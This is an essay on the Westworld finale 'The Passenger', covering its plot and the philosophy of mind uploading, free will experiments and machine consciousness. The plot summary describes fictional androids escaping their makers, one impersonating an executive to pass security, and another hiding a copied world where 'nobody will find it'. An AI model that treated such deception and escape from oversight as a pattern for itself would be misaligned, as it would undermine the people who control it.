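# "The Passenger": the Westworld finale in which the hosts escape into a virtual world

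## The story of the episode

"The Passenger" is the tenth and last episode of the second season of *Westworld*, an American science-fiction series about a theme park populated by androids. HBO first showed it on 24 June 2018. Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy, who created the series, wrote the script, and Frederick E.O. Toye directed. The episode runs 90 minutes. The series, which takes its premise from a 1973 film by Michael Crichton, lasted four seasons, from 2016 to 2022.

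In the finale, a crowd of androids leave their bodies and move, as software, into a virtual world that humans cannot enter. Viewers also see how far the park's owner has got with a secret project to copy its customers' minds. Both are forms of mind uploading, which means moving or copying a mind from its body into a computer, and both raise questions that people who think about artificial intelligence debate seriously. In another escape plot, a machine gets past its makers' security by posing as one of their executives. Joy, in TheWrap's *‘Westworld’ Co-Creator Answers Every One of Our Questions*, called it "a story about an AI revolution in a Western theme park". Asked in GamesRadar's *Westworld season 2 showrunner explains the finale’s biggest mysteries and what’s next* where the virtual world came from, she pointed to people in Silicon Valley who hope to become immortal by uploading their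 consciousness. She added that it was also the latest form of a very old idea, the afterlife.

### The park and the uprising

Westworld is a park that recreates the American West for rich visitors, called guests. Its townspeople, outlaws and ranchers are hosts, androids that look exactly like humans. Each host plays a character in a scripted storyline, and the park wipes the host's memory before the story repeats. Guests may do whatever they like to the hosts, and many of them come for the violence and the sex. The hosts' programming prevents them from hurting a guest in return. Delos, the company that owns the park, maintains that hosts are machines and cannot suffer. A host's mind sits in a pearl, a small removable unit in its head, and much of the finale depends on the fact that anyone with the right equipment can put a pearl into a different body.

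Arnold Weber and Robert Ford built the hosts. Arnold came to believe that they could become conscious and feared what the park would do to them. To stop it from opening, he had Dolores Abernathy, the host who plays a rancher's daughter, kill the other hosts and then him. The park opened anyway. Ford ran it for about thirty years with the help of Bernard Lowe, his head of programming, who learns late in the first season that he is a host modelled on Arnold. By then Ford had come to share Arnold's view and was preparing the hosts to defend themselves. At the end of the first season, Dolores, now conscious, shoots Ford in the head in front of guests and investors, and a massacre follows.

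The second season covers the next few weeks, in which most of the main characters head for the same remote valley. The hosts call it the Valley Beyond, and some of them expect to find a promised land there. The valley contains the Forge, a hidden Delos facility whose servers hold the copies of the guests. Dolores wants to use the Forge as a weapon against humanity. Akecheta, a leader of the Ghost Nation, the park's Native American hosts, has spent years looking for a door out of a world he knows to be false. Maeve Millay, who used to play the madam of the brothel and can control other hosts by thought through the network that connects them, is searching for the host child who was her daughter in an earlier storyline. The Man in Black is William, a sadistic guest who has been coming to the park for thirty years, married into the Delos family and started the copying project. Charlotte Hale,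 the executive in charge of the Delos board, wants to get the guest data out of the park. The key to the data is in the pearl of Peter Abernathy, the host who played Dolores's father, and Dolores has that pearl by the finale.

### The finale in order of events

Viewers found the order of events hard to follow because the season cuts between the war in the park and an investigation about two weeks later. Bernard, the investigators' chief witness, has also scrambled his own memories to keep the truth from them. In her interview with TheWrap, Joy compared the structure to a film noir whose witness cannot remember what happened at the crime scene.

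The earliest scene takes place years before the uprising. Dolores sits across from a host copy of Arnold and tests its fidelity, or how closely its behaviour matches the man's. The copy is very nearly right, but she tells it that small differences grow into large ones over time, and she decides to change it into someone more stable, Bernard.

The main story begins with Dolores lying beside the body of Teddy Flood, a gunfighter host who loved her. Earlier in the season she had his personality rewritten to make him hard enough to survive the war, and he killed himself when he could no longer bear it. (Joy told GamesRadar that Dolores always planned to change him back.) She takes the pearl from his head and keeps the flattened bullet. On the trail she meets the Man in Black, who has shot his daughter, Emily, because he took her for a host. He is now digging in his arm to find out whether he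 is one himself. Dolores can use him, so they ride on together, but first she slips Teddy's bullet into a chamber of his revolver. In the valley they find Bernard. The Man in Black turns on Dolores and shoots her several times with little effect, until he reaches the jammed chamber and the gun blows up in his hand. She leaves him on the ground, alive.

Meanwhile, Maeve lies on a table in the Mesa, the park's headquarters, where a technician is about to destroy her. She takes control of three decommissioned hosts. One kills him and the others repair her, and she sends a herd of host bulls through the security guards on her way out. She rides for the valley with the host outlaws Hector and Armistice, the fighter Hanaryo, the human technicians Felix and Sylvester, and Lee Sizemore, the human who wrote the park's storylines. Sizemore stays behind to delay the pursuing guards and dies delivering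 a speech he once wrote for Hector.

Inside the Forge, Dolores plugs in Abernathy's pearl, and she and Bernard enter a simulation. The System, the AI that runs it, meets them in the likeness of Logan, the dead son of the company's founder, James Delos. Its job was to copy the guests, and it has concluded from that work that people are simple and do not really choose what they do. It takes them to a library with a book of code for each of some four million guests, and Dolores begins to read. TV Tropes' *Recap / Westworld S 02 E 10 The Passenger* notes that two of the volumes she picks up, seen in freeze-frame, bear the names of Charlotte Hale and Karl Strand, Delos's head of operations, both of whom she later kills.

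Bernard learns that he has been here before and has forgotten it. He had told the System to let Dolores read the books so that she would have a "competitive advantage" among humans. HBO's short plot guide, *Westworld Season 2 Finale*, attributes that instruction to Ford, who was working through Bernard.

Ford had also made a place for the hosts who did not want a war. A new server starts up, and a bright tear called the Door opens in the air in the valley, with green country visible through it. Only hosts can see the Door, so Felix and Sylvester just see people walking off a cliff. When a host steps through, its mind passes into the virtual world that Joy calls the Sublime, and its body drops into the canyon below. A member of the Ghost Nation runs through first, and Akecheta ushers the others after him.

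Then Hale's convoy arrives. Her technicians have worked out how Maeve controls other hosts and have built that ability into Clementine, a host from Maeve's old brothel. Clementine rides down the line of waiting hosts on a pale horse, and the hosts near her begin to murder one another. Armistice shoots her, but her corpse keeps sending the signal. Hector, Armistice and Hanaryo die fighting the mob. Maeve reaches her daughter and sends her towards the Door with the host who now plays the girl's mother, then uses all her strength to freeze the attackers. The two get across. The guards shoot Maeve, and they shoot Akecheta too as he steps through, but he arrives on the other side unharmed and finds Kohana, the partner whom the park's technicians took from him long before. The Door closes behind him. Doux Reviews' *Westworld* estimates that about a third of the hosts make it through.

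Dolores watches the crossing from the library and takes the Sublime for another of Ford's false worlds. She wants the real world, which the humans have kept for themselves. Bernard objects that the others have made their choice. She leaves the simulation, starts to delete the guest data and overrides the pumps, so that seawater pours into the Forge and the valley. Bernard shoots her, halts the deletion and takes out Abernathy's pearl, but he cannot stop the water. Refinery29 (2018) pointed out that Dolores's flood explains the lagoon in the season's first episode, where Delos's men found hundreds of dead hosts and Bernard told them that he had killed them all.

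Bernard soon regrets shooting Dolores. At the Mesa, his colleague Elsie Hughes confronts Hale about the secret project, hoping to win some protection for him, and Hale shoots her through the heart while Bernard looks on. In despair, he imagines that he is being guided by Ford, whose mind he had carried in his own head for part of the season. He had already deleted Ford, and the plan is his own. He builds a host copy of Hale and puts Dolores's pearl inside it. Dolores walks up to the original Hale, remarks that Hale had wanted to live forever, and shoots her. Bernard then scrambles his own memories.

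Strand arrives days later with a recovery team, and the Hale who receives him is already Dolores. They take Bernard down to the drained Forge and find Abernathy's pearl hidden in Dolores's old body. Strand's man Antoine Costa plugs it in and prepares to send the guest data out by satellite. Bernard then remembers everything, and Dolores kills Strand and Costa. Having changed her mind about the Sublime, she adds Teddy to it, redirects the satellite link, and transmits the whole world to a place where, she tells Bernard, nobody will find it. Hooton (2018), in *Westworld season 2 episode 10*, asked Joy whether there must still be a server somewhere that people could track down. She said only that the data is presumably stored somewhere. Dolores then shoots Bernard, explaining almost apologetically that the two of them could never have got out as themselves.

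At the evacuation point Ashley Stubbs, the park's head of security, stops Dolores. He tells her that Ford hired him to look after the hosts inside the park and that he is unsure what to do about any outside it, then lets her through. Joy confirmed to TheWrap that Stubbs is also a host and that Ford planted him among the staff. Dolores crosses to the mainland by boat with five pearls in her handbag. The Man in Black, badly injured, is among the survivors.

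The last scenes take place in a house that Arnold began for his family and Ford finished as a refuge for any host who escaped. Dolores makes herself a new body that looks like her old one and rebuilds Bernard from her memories of him. She tells him that they will not be friends or allies, but that their kind will need them both. Another host now occupies Hale's body. Nolan and Joy do not reveal which one, or whose minds the pearls contain, though Joy told Hooton that the pearls hold five different hosts. In a scene after the credits, set in the far future, a host version of Emily tests a version of the Man in Black.

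### The guest data and the name of the Sublime

Accounts of the finale disagree about what became of the copied guests. Refinery29's recapper thought that Bernard had erased them, and that this was what he meant when he told Strand he had killed "them". TV Tropes also says that Bernard erased the copies, to make room for the hosts. TheWrap's interviewer asked Joy a question that assumed the data was gone, and she answered without addressing that assumption. The synopsis in Westworld Wiki's *The Passenger*, which draws on HBO's own recap, instead takes "them" to mean the human race, whose deaths Bernard has set in motion by bringing Dolores back. HBO's guide says only that Dolores "tries to destroy the Forge".

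The third season suggests that the copies survived. According to GameSpot's *HBO Westworld Season 3 Ending*, that season's villain hunts for the Sublime because Delos's archive on its guests is stored there. Dolores therefore seems to have sent the guests' data away with the hosts, or at least the writers seem to have decided later that she had. How much she had deleted before Bernard shot her is unknown.

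The name "the Sublime" probably comes from Joy's interviews rather than from this episode's script. During the season the characters speak of the Door and the Valley Beyond, and HBO calls the virtual world a "virtual eden". Doux Reviews and TV Tropes both credit the name "the Sublime" to the show's makers. Joy used it freely after the finale, even as a verb when she told TheWrap that the hosts who stayed behind "did not 'sublime'". It is clearer than "the Valley Beyond", which can also mean the physical valley where the bodies fell.

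## Copying the guests' minds, and the claim that humans have no free will

The cowboy hats that the park hands out are brain scanners, which Delos used for decades to record guests without their knowledge. William lets this slip to his daughter in the season's ninth episode, as Jaworski wrote in *Westworld's secret weapon has been under our nose this entire time*. Officially, according to Westworld Wiki, Delos built the Forge to understand its customers better. Its secret aim was to put copies of selected guests into host bodies so that they would never have to die. The review by Cinema St. Louis, a film organisation, adds that Delos's profiles of the guests also drew on their genetic material.

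### How Delos tried to copy its founder

James Delos was the first subject. The System had a record of what he did as a guest, which Bernard calls the baseline. It wrote a program to imitate him, ran the program through a simulated park and compared its choices with his. According to Westworld Wiki, it went through 18 million versions before one made the same decisions he had. Scientists at Delos then put his copied mind into a pearl, and the pearl into a replica of his body.

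In the fourth episode, "The Riddle of the Sphinx", a copy of James Delos lives in a sealed white room with an exercise bike and a Rolling Stones record, and believes that he is a patient under observation. The real Delos died about three decades before the uprising, by The Ringer's (2018) estimate. William visits the copy with a bottle of Scotch and says that only a "baseline interview" remains. In Refinery29's transcript, William describes this as a conversation that the staff can refer back to. The real Delos once had the same conversation, so the staff can compare the copy's answers with his.

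The copy starts well, then begins to twitch and freeze. William calls this a "cognitive plateau" and compares the mind's rejection of reality to a body's rejection of a transplanted organ. He leaves, and his staff burn the room with the copy inside. Rappler's *Recap* counts 149 attempts, and William is an old man by the last one. Vice read the episode as a warning to transhumanists, who hope that technology will let people outlive their bodies, because Delos had tried to escape death and got "a new kind of hell".

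In the finale the System explains why the copies failed. It had looked for the reasons behind people's decisions, and it takes Dolores and Bernard to the memory where the search always ended. In it, Logan, who is addicted to drugs, begs his father, James Delos, for help. Delos turns him away, and Logan dies of an overdose some months later. Every version of Delos came back to that moment. Bernard asks whether this means that humans cannot change, and the System answers, "The best they can do is live according to their code." It had assumed that human minds were intricate, so it made its copies too complicated. According to Gizmodo Australia, the result was that the copies worked in the database but broke down outside it.

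The program that finally satisfied the System is 10,247 lines long. The figure comes from the dialogue, and Rappler, Inverse's *How 'Westworld' Season 2's Big Twist Can Be Explained With MRI Technology* and Thomas (2018), in *Westworld 2.10 Review*, all give it exactly. Other reviewers misremembered it, with Cinema St. Louis giving about 15,000 lines and VODzilla.co's *UK TV review* only 1,000. At forty lines to the page, the program would fill about 256 pages, which is consistent with the slim volume the System takes from the shelf.

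Dolores did a more modest version of this work on the copy of Arnold, with no hat data and only her memory of him to judge it against. Pavlica's *Westworld Season 2 Episode 10 Review* (2018) transcribes the dialogue in which, at trial 11,927, she wonders whether to stop aiming for a match, since the real Arnold "didn't make it". Gizmodo Australia takes this to mean that the accurate copies killed themselves, as Arnold had.

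### Is a program that repeats a person's choices that person?

Delos's plan depends on an argument that nobody in the story spells out:

1. The program makes every choice that the record shows the person making.
2. A program that does this has captured whatever produced those choices.
3. Whatever produced those choices is the person.

If all three are true, the program is the person. But a program can match a record without capturing what produced it. For example, doubling produces the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. These are also the largest numbers of pieces a disc can be cut into by drawing straight lines between one, two, three, four and five points on its edge. Both rules fit all five numbers, but the next number is 32 under doubling and 31 for the disc.

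People leave far more room for this than number sequences do. Suppose a guest goes home and faces twenty yes-or-no choices unlike any she met in the park. There are 2<sup>20</sup> ways of answering them, over a million, and for each there is a program that matches her park record exactly. The System cannot tell from the record which of these programs is hers. A week in the park is also an unusual sample of anyone's life, because nothing a guest does there has consequences.

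Memory is an even harder problem. In *Get to the Next Screen* (Wrong Questions, 2018), Abigail Nussbaum asked how the park could recreate a guest's memories of events outside it, and noted that nobody in the series addresses this. The scene with Logan, for example, took place at the family mansion. A copied husband who could not remember his wedding would not fool his wife for long. James Delos agreed to the experiment and could have told the scientists about his life, but most of the four million guests did not know about it. The writers could reply that the hats read memories straight from the brain. According to Inverse, the nearest real device is the fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Each point in its images averages over a very large number of neurons, so the scanner cannot produce a detailed record of what a person remembers.

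The System's discovery that simpler copies work better has a well-established parallel in statistics, the problem of overfitting. A model with too many adjustable parts can match its training data perfectly, including the accidents, and then fail on anything new. A simpler model often predicts better. This happens because the data are limited, and it can happen however complicated the thing being modelled is. The System has found that a short program is the best it can do with the data the hats collected, but it concludes that people are short programs, which is a much larger claim. The later seasons don't show that the shorter code solved the problem, either. In the fourth-season episode "Fidelity" (2022), a host has made 278 copies of a man named Caleb Nichols, and they break down too.

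James Delos's code, at 10,247 lines, is short by software standards. Thomas compared it with Windows 10, which has fifty million lines, and an average phone app, which has about 100,000, while conceding that what each line does matters more than how many there are. David Eagleman, the neuroscientist who advised the writers, told Hsu in *'Westworld' Science Advisor Talks Brains and AI* that the brain has almost 100 billion neurons with about 10,000 connections each. That is roughly 10<sup>15</sup> connections, or about a hundred billion for every line of Delos's code. Lines and connections are different units, however, and much of the brain's wiring is for seeing, walking and talking, which a host's pearl can already do. On the most charitable reading, the book holds only the rules by which Delos made decisions, and his memories and skills are stored somewhere else. It would then be a summary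 of his character, and bringing him back would still require the rest.

Eagleman thought uploading was possible in principle. He argued that if the brain is made of parts, it should be possible to rebuild its workings in another material, though whether the result would be conscious is an open question. In 2018 he guessed that computers would need another 50 or 100 years to become powerful enough to try simulating a whole human brain, but added that any such number was made up. Since then the clearest progress has come from small animals. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's wiring to build a simplified simulation that correctly predicted which neurons set off feeding. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain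 containing about half a billion connections. By Eagleman's figures, a human brain has twenty million times as many connections as the fly's, and as of late 2026 nobody has emulated a human brain.

Delos's method, which works from behaviour, has advanced faster. Companies already build chatbots from the messages and recollections of the dead. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested how well a language model can stand in for a particular living person. They gave models a panel of Americans' answers to hundreds of survey questions, then put these "digital twins" and the people through 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. In the results they posted in 2025, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The twins also varied less from one another than the people did. Newer models may well do better,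 but the study tested whether a model fitted to someone's past answers can give that person's answers to new questions, an ability that Delos needed and the System never checked.

Even a perfect mimic might not give James Delos what he paid for. He plainly wanted to go on having experiences, since he asks William when he can get out of his room. In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, which mentions *Westworld* as a popular portrayal of the idea, Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2024) separate three reasons for wanting to outlive one's body: to go on having experiences, to leave a mark on the world, and to look after particular people. They argue that a chatbot trained on someone's records could partly serve the last two, for example by finishing a dying novelist's book from her outline. They think it probably would not preserve her experience, and they take no side on whether any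 such copy could be the same person.

### From predictable to unfree

The System also concludes from its four million books that because its models predict what guests will do, the guests do not really choose and therefore cannot change. Bernard later takes up the idea in despair and asks whether free will exists for anyone or is "just a collective delusion". The Ford he is imagining answers that something truly free would have to be able to question its fundamental drives and change them. Bernard replies, "Our hosts." On this view, the hosts are free because they can rewrite themselves, unlike the humans who built them.

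Nussbaum objected that the story moves too quickly from people being predictable to their having no free will, and then to their being unable to outgrow their prejudices. She also pointed out that the System's subjects were all rich and bored enough to pay a fortune for a violent, cowboy-themed game. No character remarks that they might be an unfair sample of humanity.

The experiment is also flawed. The System discarded versions of James Delos until it had one that made the same decisions he had. It then reports that its versions of Delos always end up at the same moment. Since it kept only the versions that matched his past, this result is no evidence that the real Delos could not have acted otherwise.

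The scene after the credits has the same problem. William comes out of the lift into a ruined Forge and assumes he is in a simulation. Emily tells him he is not, and Cinema St. Louis noticed that the picture lacks the letterboxing used in the simulated scenes. Asked what he had hoped to prove, William says, "That no system can tell me who I am." Emily then begins an interview to verify his fidelity. Lisa Joy told GamesRadar that he has been living through the whole season again and again, to see whether he ever deviates, and that he kills his daughter every time. She would not say exactly what he is. She told Hooton that "so far he has disappointed". But selecting for fidelity conflicts with looking for deviation. If William is a copy, and his makers keep only copies that match the original, they have already discarded any William who might have spared Emily.

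Even if the copies were perfect and nobody had filtered them, a different result on a later run would not show that William was free. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen used almost this case in a 2000 paper, "Free Will Remains a Mystery". He imagined God returning the world to the moment before a woman chooses between lying and telling the truth, then replaying it a thousand times. If she lies in about half the replays, her choice starts to look like the toss of a coin. Getting the same result every time would not rule out freedom either, since a person who faces the same situation with no memory of last time has the same reasons to make the same choice.

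Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, go further and hold that an action can be both fully predictable and free. They ask whether it comes from the person's own reasons and whether better reasons would have changed it. On this view, an honest woman can freely hand in a lost wallet even if anyone who knows her well could predict that she would. William's case is less clear because he mistook Emily for a host when he shot her. A compatibilist would ask whether he could have taken in the evidence that she was human. Even if he failed the same test a thousand times, that would not settle the question.

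The finale also includes a human who changes, Lee Sizemore. He begins the season as a vain, cowardly writer who thinks little of the hosts, and he dies to save them. Pavlica took him as proof that some people can change, and thought Dolores had never known any human well enough to find this out. Gizmodo Australia found his sacrifice needless and out of character. That is a criticism of the writing, but if it is fair, Sizemore's past behavior was also a poor guide to what he would do. His change doesn't prove that humans have free will, however. Cinema St. Louis pointed out that people plainly change, as recovering addicts do, but that each change might be the inevitable result of what came before it.

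Humans seem to pass Ford's test. In a well-known 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt argued that persons are distinguished by having desires about their desires, such as an addict's wish to be rid of the craving. In his view, people have free will when they can make the desire that moves them the one they want to be moved by. Humans do this slowly and often fail, whereas a host can in principle do it with an edit. But a host who rewrites one drive does so because of another, and if it must have chosen that one too, the chain never ends. Galen Strawson has used this argument against the idea that anyone, human or machine, could be wholly self-made. Nobody passes Ford's test if it requires choosing every drive, though a looser version would admit the addict as well as Dolores.

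The hosts' own record of free choice is not so impressive. Dolores does change her mind about the Sublime, but Teddy changes because she rewrites him, and it destroys him. Nussbaum noted that Maeve, Dolores and Teddy all ask whether they should obey attachments that somebody programmed into them, and all three end up obeying. Cranmer (2018), in *Westworld Season Finale, 2.10*, doubted that the hosts had overcome anything, since at the end Dolores still wants to kill the humans and Bernard still wants to stop her. Nobody ran 18 million copies of Dolores through the Forge to see whether she always makes the same choices. The characters also disagree about what drives humans. Bernard calls them an algorithm "designed to survive at all costs", but Dolores has already told William that his species craves death.

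None of this necessarily reflects badly on the writers, because the System and Bernard are characters and may be wrong. Thomas thought the denial of free will set up the next part of the story and was not the episode's main statement. Cinema St. Louis praised the writers for leaving Bernard's question open. Before the finale, Eagleman said he loved how they left such questions unanswered. Joy described Dolores to GamesRadar as coming "to embrace her own free will". Jonathan Nolan, however, appears to have come to share the System's opinion of humans.

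### The title, and what the brain experiments found

The week before the broadcast, Nolan and Joy took questions after a screening at BFI Southbank in London (Mellor, 2018). Nolan said the idea that humans lack free will had begun as something of a science-fiction conceit, but the more the writers read, the more evidence they found that it was true. The title comes partly from this idea. In the episode, Bernard says that humans only think they are in control, and Ford supplies the word "passengers". Nolan compared consciousness to Maggie, the baby in the opening of *The Simpsons*, who turns a toy steering wheel while her mother, Marge, who represents the subconscious, drives the car.

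As evidence, Nolan cited brain-imaging experiments in which people choose between a left and a right button. He said that something else in the brain has already made the choice "a millisecond or so" before the person consciously makes it. This line of research goes back to Benjamin Libet, who published his best-known results with colleagues in 1983. Libet's volunteers flexed a hand whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a slow build-up of activity, called the readiness potential, starting about 550 milliseconds before the movement. The reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement, so the gap was around 350 milliseconds, hundreds of times longer than Nolan said. Nobody can time an urge precisely enough for a one-millisecond gap to be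 meaningful.

Nolan's two buttons sound more like a 2008 experiment in which Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used fMRI to find patterns of brain activity that hinted, up to ten seconds ahead, at which button a person would press. But the predictions were right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Those figures suggest that the early brain activity has only weak control over the choice.

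Libet believed that people could still veto an action in the last fraction of a second, so he did not think he had ruled out free will. Later researchers have questioned whether the readiness potential is a decision. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that a person with no reason to move at any particular moment moves when the drift crosses a threshold. Aligning recordings of many such movements and averaging the activity before them produces a steady rise, even though the brain did not decide to move until near the end.

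Nolan said that an Atlantic article had informed the episode. It was probably, as Mellor guessed, Stephen Cave's 2016 piece, which argues that free will is an illusion and that people are better off believing in it. Cave relied on experiments in which volunteers cheated more after reading that free will does not exist. In 2022, Oliver Genschow and colleagues pooled studies of this kind and found that such reading weakens people's belief in free will, but they found no good evidence that it changes how people behave.

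What people are deciding also matters. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked volunteers to choose between two charities. In some trials the choice affected which charity would get a real donation, and in others both would get the same amount regardless. The readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference and was largely absent before the ones that did. James Delos's decision to turn away his son was much more like the choices that made a difference.

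## The hosts' consciousness and their escape into a virtual world

When Bernard says that the hosts are free, he assumes they are conscious. The two men who built them never agreed on what it would mean for a host to be conscious.

Arnold thought a host could become conscious in steps. He drew them as a pyramid, with memory at the bottom, then improvisation, then self-interest, and left the top blank. In the first season's third episode, Dolores aims a gun at a man who is about to attack her but can't fire. Then she remembers the Man in Black attacking her in the same barn, hears a voice telling her to kill, and shoots. The Julian Jaynes Society's *Westworld and the Bicameral Mind* (2016) compares her to the heroes of the *Iliad*, who act when a god speaks to them.

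The comparison comes from the psychologist Julian Jaynes, who argued in a 1976 book that people became conscious in the modern sense only about three thousand years ago. Before then, he thought, one half of the brain gave orders and the other half heard them as the voices of gods. Arnold made the hosts hear their programming as a voice, hoping that each would eventually hear its own voice instead. Ford tells Bernard that the theory may be wrong about humans but could still serve as a blueprint for an artificial mind. Arnold later replaced the pyramid with a maze, having decided that consciousness was "a journey inward". *Westworld and the Bicameral Mind* (Kuijsten, 2016) places the centre of the maze at the point where Arnold's guiding voice becomes the host's own inner dialogue. Dolores reaches it at the end of the first season.

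In the finale, Bernard becomes conscious, as other hosts have before him, when he realises that he has been supplying both sides of his conversation with Ford. Joy told TheWrap that this is the story of "a new Host, kind of blooming into consciousness".

Bernard had mourned a son and had an affair with a colleague long before he recognised the voice in his head as his own. If he was not conscious until then, he did not feel that grief. Many people hear voices they do not recognise as their own, and they are conscious. The philosopher Ned Block made a related objection to Jaynes in 1981, that a people could be conscious without having the concept of consciousness. Recognising one's own voice is a kind of self-knowledge, and a creature might be able to suffer without it.

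Ford thinks the top of the pyramid is blank because nothing belongs there. When Bernard asks how his pain differs from Ford's, Ford replies, "We can't define consciousness because consciousness does not exist." If no threshold separates hosts from humans, Delos has no grounds for counting only human pain.

In *The maze wasn't made for you*, Favard reads Ford as a physicalist, someone who thinks the mind is entirely physical. He places Arnold nearer to David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the "hard problem" of explaining why being conscious feels like anything. Neither label fits well. Most physicalists believe consciousness exists, and Ford sounds more like illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, who think the brain misrepresents its own workings to itself. Arnold's steps are abilities an engineer could test for. Chalmers counts explaining such abilities among the "easy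 problems", and argues that someone could solve all of them without learning why experience exists.

Chalmers imagines a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that behaves identically but feels nothing. Hosts are not physical duplicates of anyone, but the same doubt applies because nothing Dolores does on screen proves that she feels anything. The writers can only stipulate that she does. They show her memories from her point of view, and viewers accept that she has experiences, much as they accept the ghost in *Hamlet*. This establishes that she is conscious within the story, but it is not evidence about real machines.

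Favard also suggests that if hosts made of printed flesh become conscious, the series may be endorsing physicalism. However, a host's mind is in its pearl, and Chalmers, who is not a physicalist, has argued that a silicon system organised like a brain would have the same experiences as the brain.

To believe the hosts are conscious in the Sublime, we must also assume that a program can be conscious without a body. The System ran 18 million versions of James Delos in the same facility. If running the right program there is enough to make Akecheta conscious, many of the discarded versions of Delos may have been conscious too, a troubling possibility that nobody in the episode mentions.

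### Do the hosts survive the Door?

Joy told The Hollywood Reporter that the hosts' bodies "are simply constructs" and that the hosts are digital beings in the truest sense. This explains why the Door works where Delos's project failed. Uploading a human requires extracting the mind from a brain, whereas a host's mind is already data. But even a perfect transfer could leave the original dead and a copy in its place.

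Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroying the body in the process, and another machine builds a replica on Mars. Parfit asked whether the traveller has arrived or died. He thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, whatever their cause. On his account, the replica is the traveller only if no one else has an equal claim to be him. If the first machine left the traveller alive, there would be two candidates, and they could not both be him. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters, and that being replaced by a replica is about as good as ordinary survival.

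Dolores's return is the easiest case. Bernard moves her pearl into a new body, which is much like a brain transplant. At the Door, the pearl stays behind in the falling body and only its contents cross. Joy told TheWrap that the pearls of hosts who did not cross "still contain their information", which implies that crossing empties a pearl. A computer moves a file between disks by copying it and then deleting the original. If the Door works this way, without the deletion there would be two Akechetas.

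Parfit would say that Akecheta has what matters in survival. But if a mind cannot outlast the physical thing that runs it, Akecheta died at the threshold, and a newcomer with his memories found Kohana. The newcomer would feel exactly as if he had survived, so we can't tell from his joy whether Akecheta did.

Teddy's mind is switched off for about two weeks between his suicide and his upload. The gap need not matter. Eagleman (2018) points out in *How memory relates to consciousness* that the whole universe might have frozen for ten thousand years two seconds ago, and nobody would know. It is harder to say which Teddy wakes up, because the episode does not show whether Dolores undid her changes to him before the upload. Either she has preserved the mind he wanted to escape, or she has edited him a second time.

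Bernard has the weakest claim to survival, because Dolores rebuilds him from her memory of what he said and did. Anything he never told or showed her would be missing or a guess. In the fourth season, Bernard makes the same kind of copy, a model of Maeve that he uses to predict what the real Maeve will do. The model predicts that she will not help if he tells her the truth, but he tells her anyway and she helps. As Joy put it in TV Insider's *‘Westworld’ Co-Creator Lisa Joy on Dolores’ Final Game, Hopes for Season 5*, "even Bernard can be surprised." The rebuilt Bernard could differ from the original in the same way, and nobody is left who could correct him.

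The third season also presents the case with two candidates. The host in Hale's body turns out to be a copy of Dolores. She starts with the same memories, lives among Hale's family, and comes to reject the Dolores she was copied from. The two have equal claims to be the Dolores who left the park, and by the end they are plainly different people.

### Is the Sublime a gilded cage?

Joy told GamesRadar that it seemed logical for the hosts to divide over the virtual world, since they would not all want the same kind of freedom. Dolores calls it a gilded cage, and Bernard answers that the others have chosen it. Maeve is less interested in the argument. Joy told Hooton that Maeve wants her daughter to grow up in safety, and that no mother likes the idea of raising a child in a war, even a just one. The girl is too young to decide, so Maeve decides for her.

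Dolores objects that the Sublime is unreal, that it leaves the hosts at other people's mercy, and that moving there means giving up a world the humans have kept from them.

On the first, Dolores tells Bernard that what is real is irreplaceable. She is quoting Arnold, who gives her this definition in the season's opening scene. She tells him there that his answer isn't completely honest. The standard is awkward for a host to use, because it would make anything replaceable unreal, including Dolores, who gets two new bodies in this episode alone.

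Robert Nozick made a better argument for her side in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes in their brains. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and not to be confined to a human-made reality.

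Nozick's first two reasons hardly count against the Sublime, because its inhabitants make their own decisions, which affect other minds, and they know where they are. The park was much more like Nozick's machine, since the hosts there lived scripted lives without knowing it. His third reason has more force because Ford designed the Sublime, although he also designed the hosts.

People may also refuse to plug in because they prefer the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students whether they would leave such a machine if they learned they were already in one. 87 per cent chose to stay when told that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, compared with slightly under half when told only that their real lives were different. The hosts in the valley are closer to the prisoners, since Hale's guards are behind them and they face the repair shop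 if they lose.

Chalmers goes further in *Reality+* (2022) and argues that virtual worlds are real. A virtual tree is a pattern of data in a computer, and it affects whoever walks into it. People in a virtual world can build things, keep promises and love one another, so their lives can have meaning. He allows that someone might reasonably value nature, or the original physical world, for its own sake. But it is not obvious why a host should consider the physical world home. The park was physical, and its owners still lied to the hosts and controlled them, as they could in any kind of world.

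Dolores's last complaint is about justice. "I want their world! The one they've denied us," she says in the line that opens Doux Reviews' account of the episode. If humans have wrongly shut the hosts out of that world, offering them a virtual one does not put that right, however pleasant it is and even if its trees are real. Akecheta is still entitled to give up his own claim to the humans' world, though not Dolores's, and she can't insist that he keep fighting for it.

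Joy told Hooton that the season plays with manifest destiny, the nineteenth-century belief that the United States was meant to spread across North America, and that the hosts want a patch of land to claim as their own. Settlers who acted on that belief drove out the people already living there. In the finale, the hosts who play Native Americans lead the way into a virtual land where they displace nobody. Dolores instead wants inhabited land, and Joy described her goal as conquering a world "that was not settled by her kind".

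### Who controls the machines?

The later plot tests Dolores's other complaint, that people outside can reach the Sublime. She gives the first evidence of this when she floods the building that houses it. Even a broken pump there now threatens the whole world of the hosts who have just crossed.

Her solution is to send the Sublime away and lock it. According to Westworld Wiki, it takes up 1.2 exabytes (1.2 million terabytes) and goes from the Forge to a satellite and later to a dam. At a terabit per second, which is very fast for a satellite link, the transfer would take about 111 days, but Strand's equipment completes it during a conversation.

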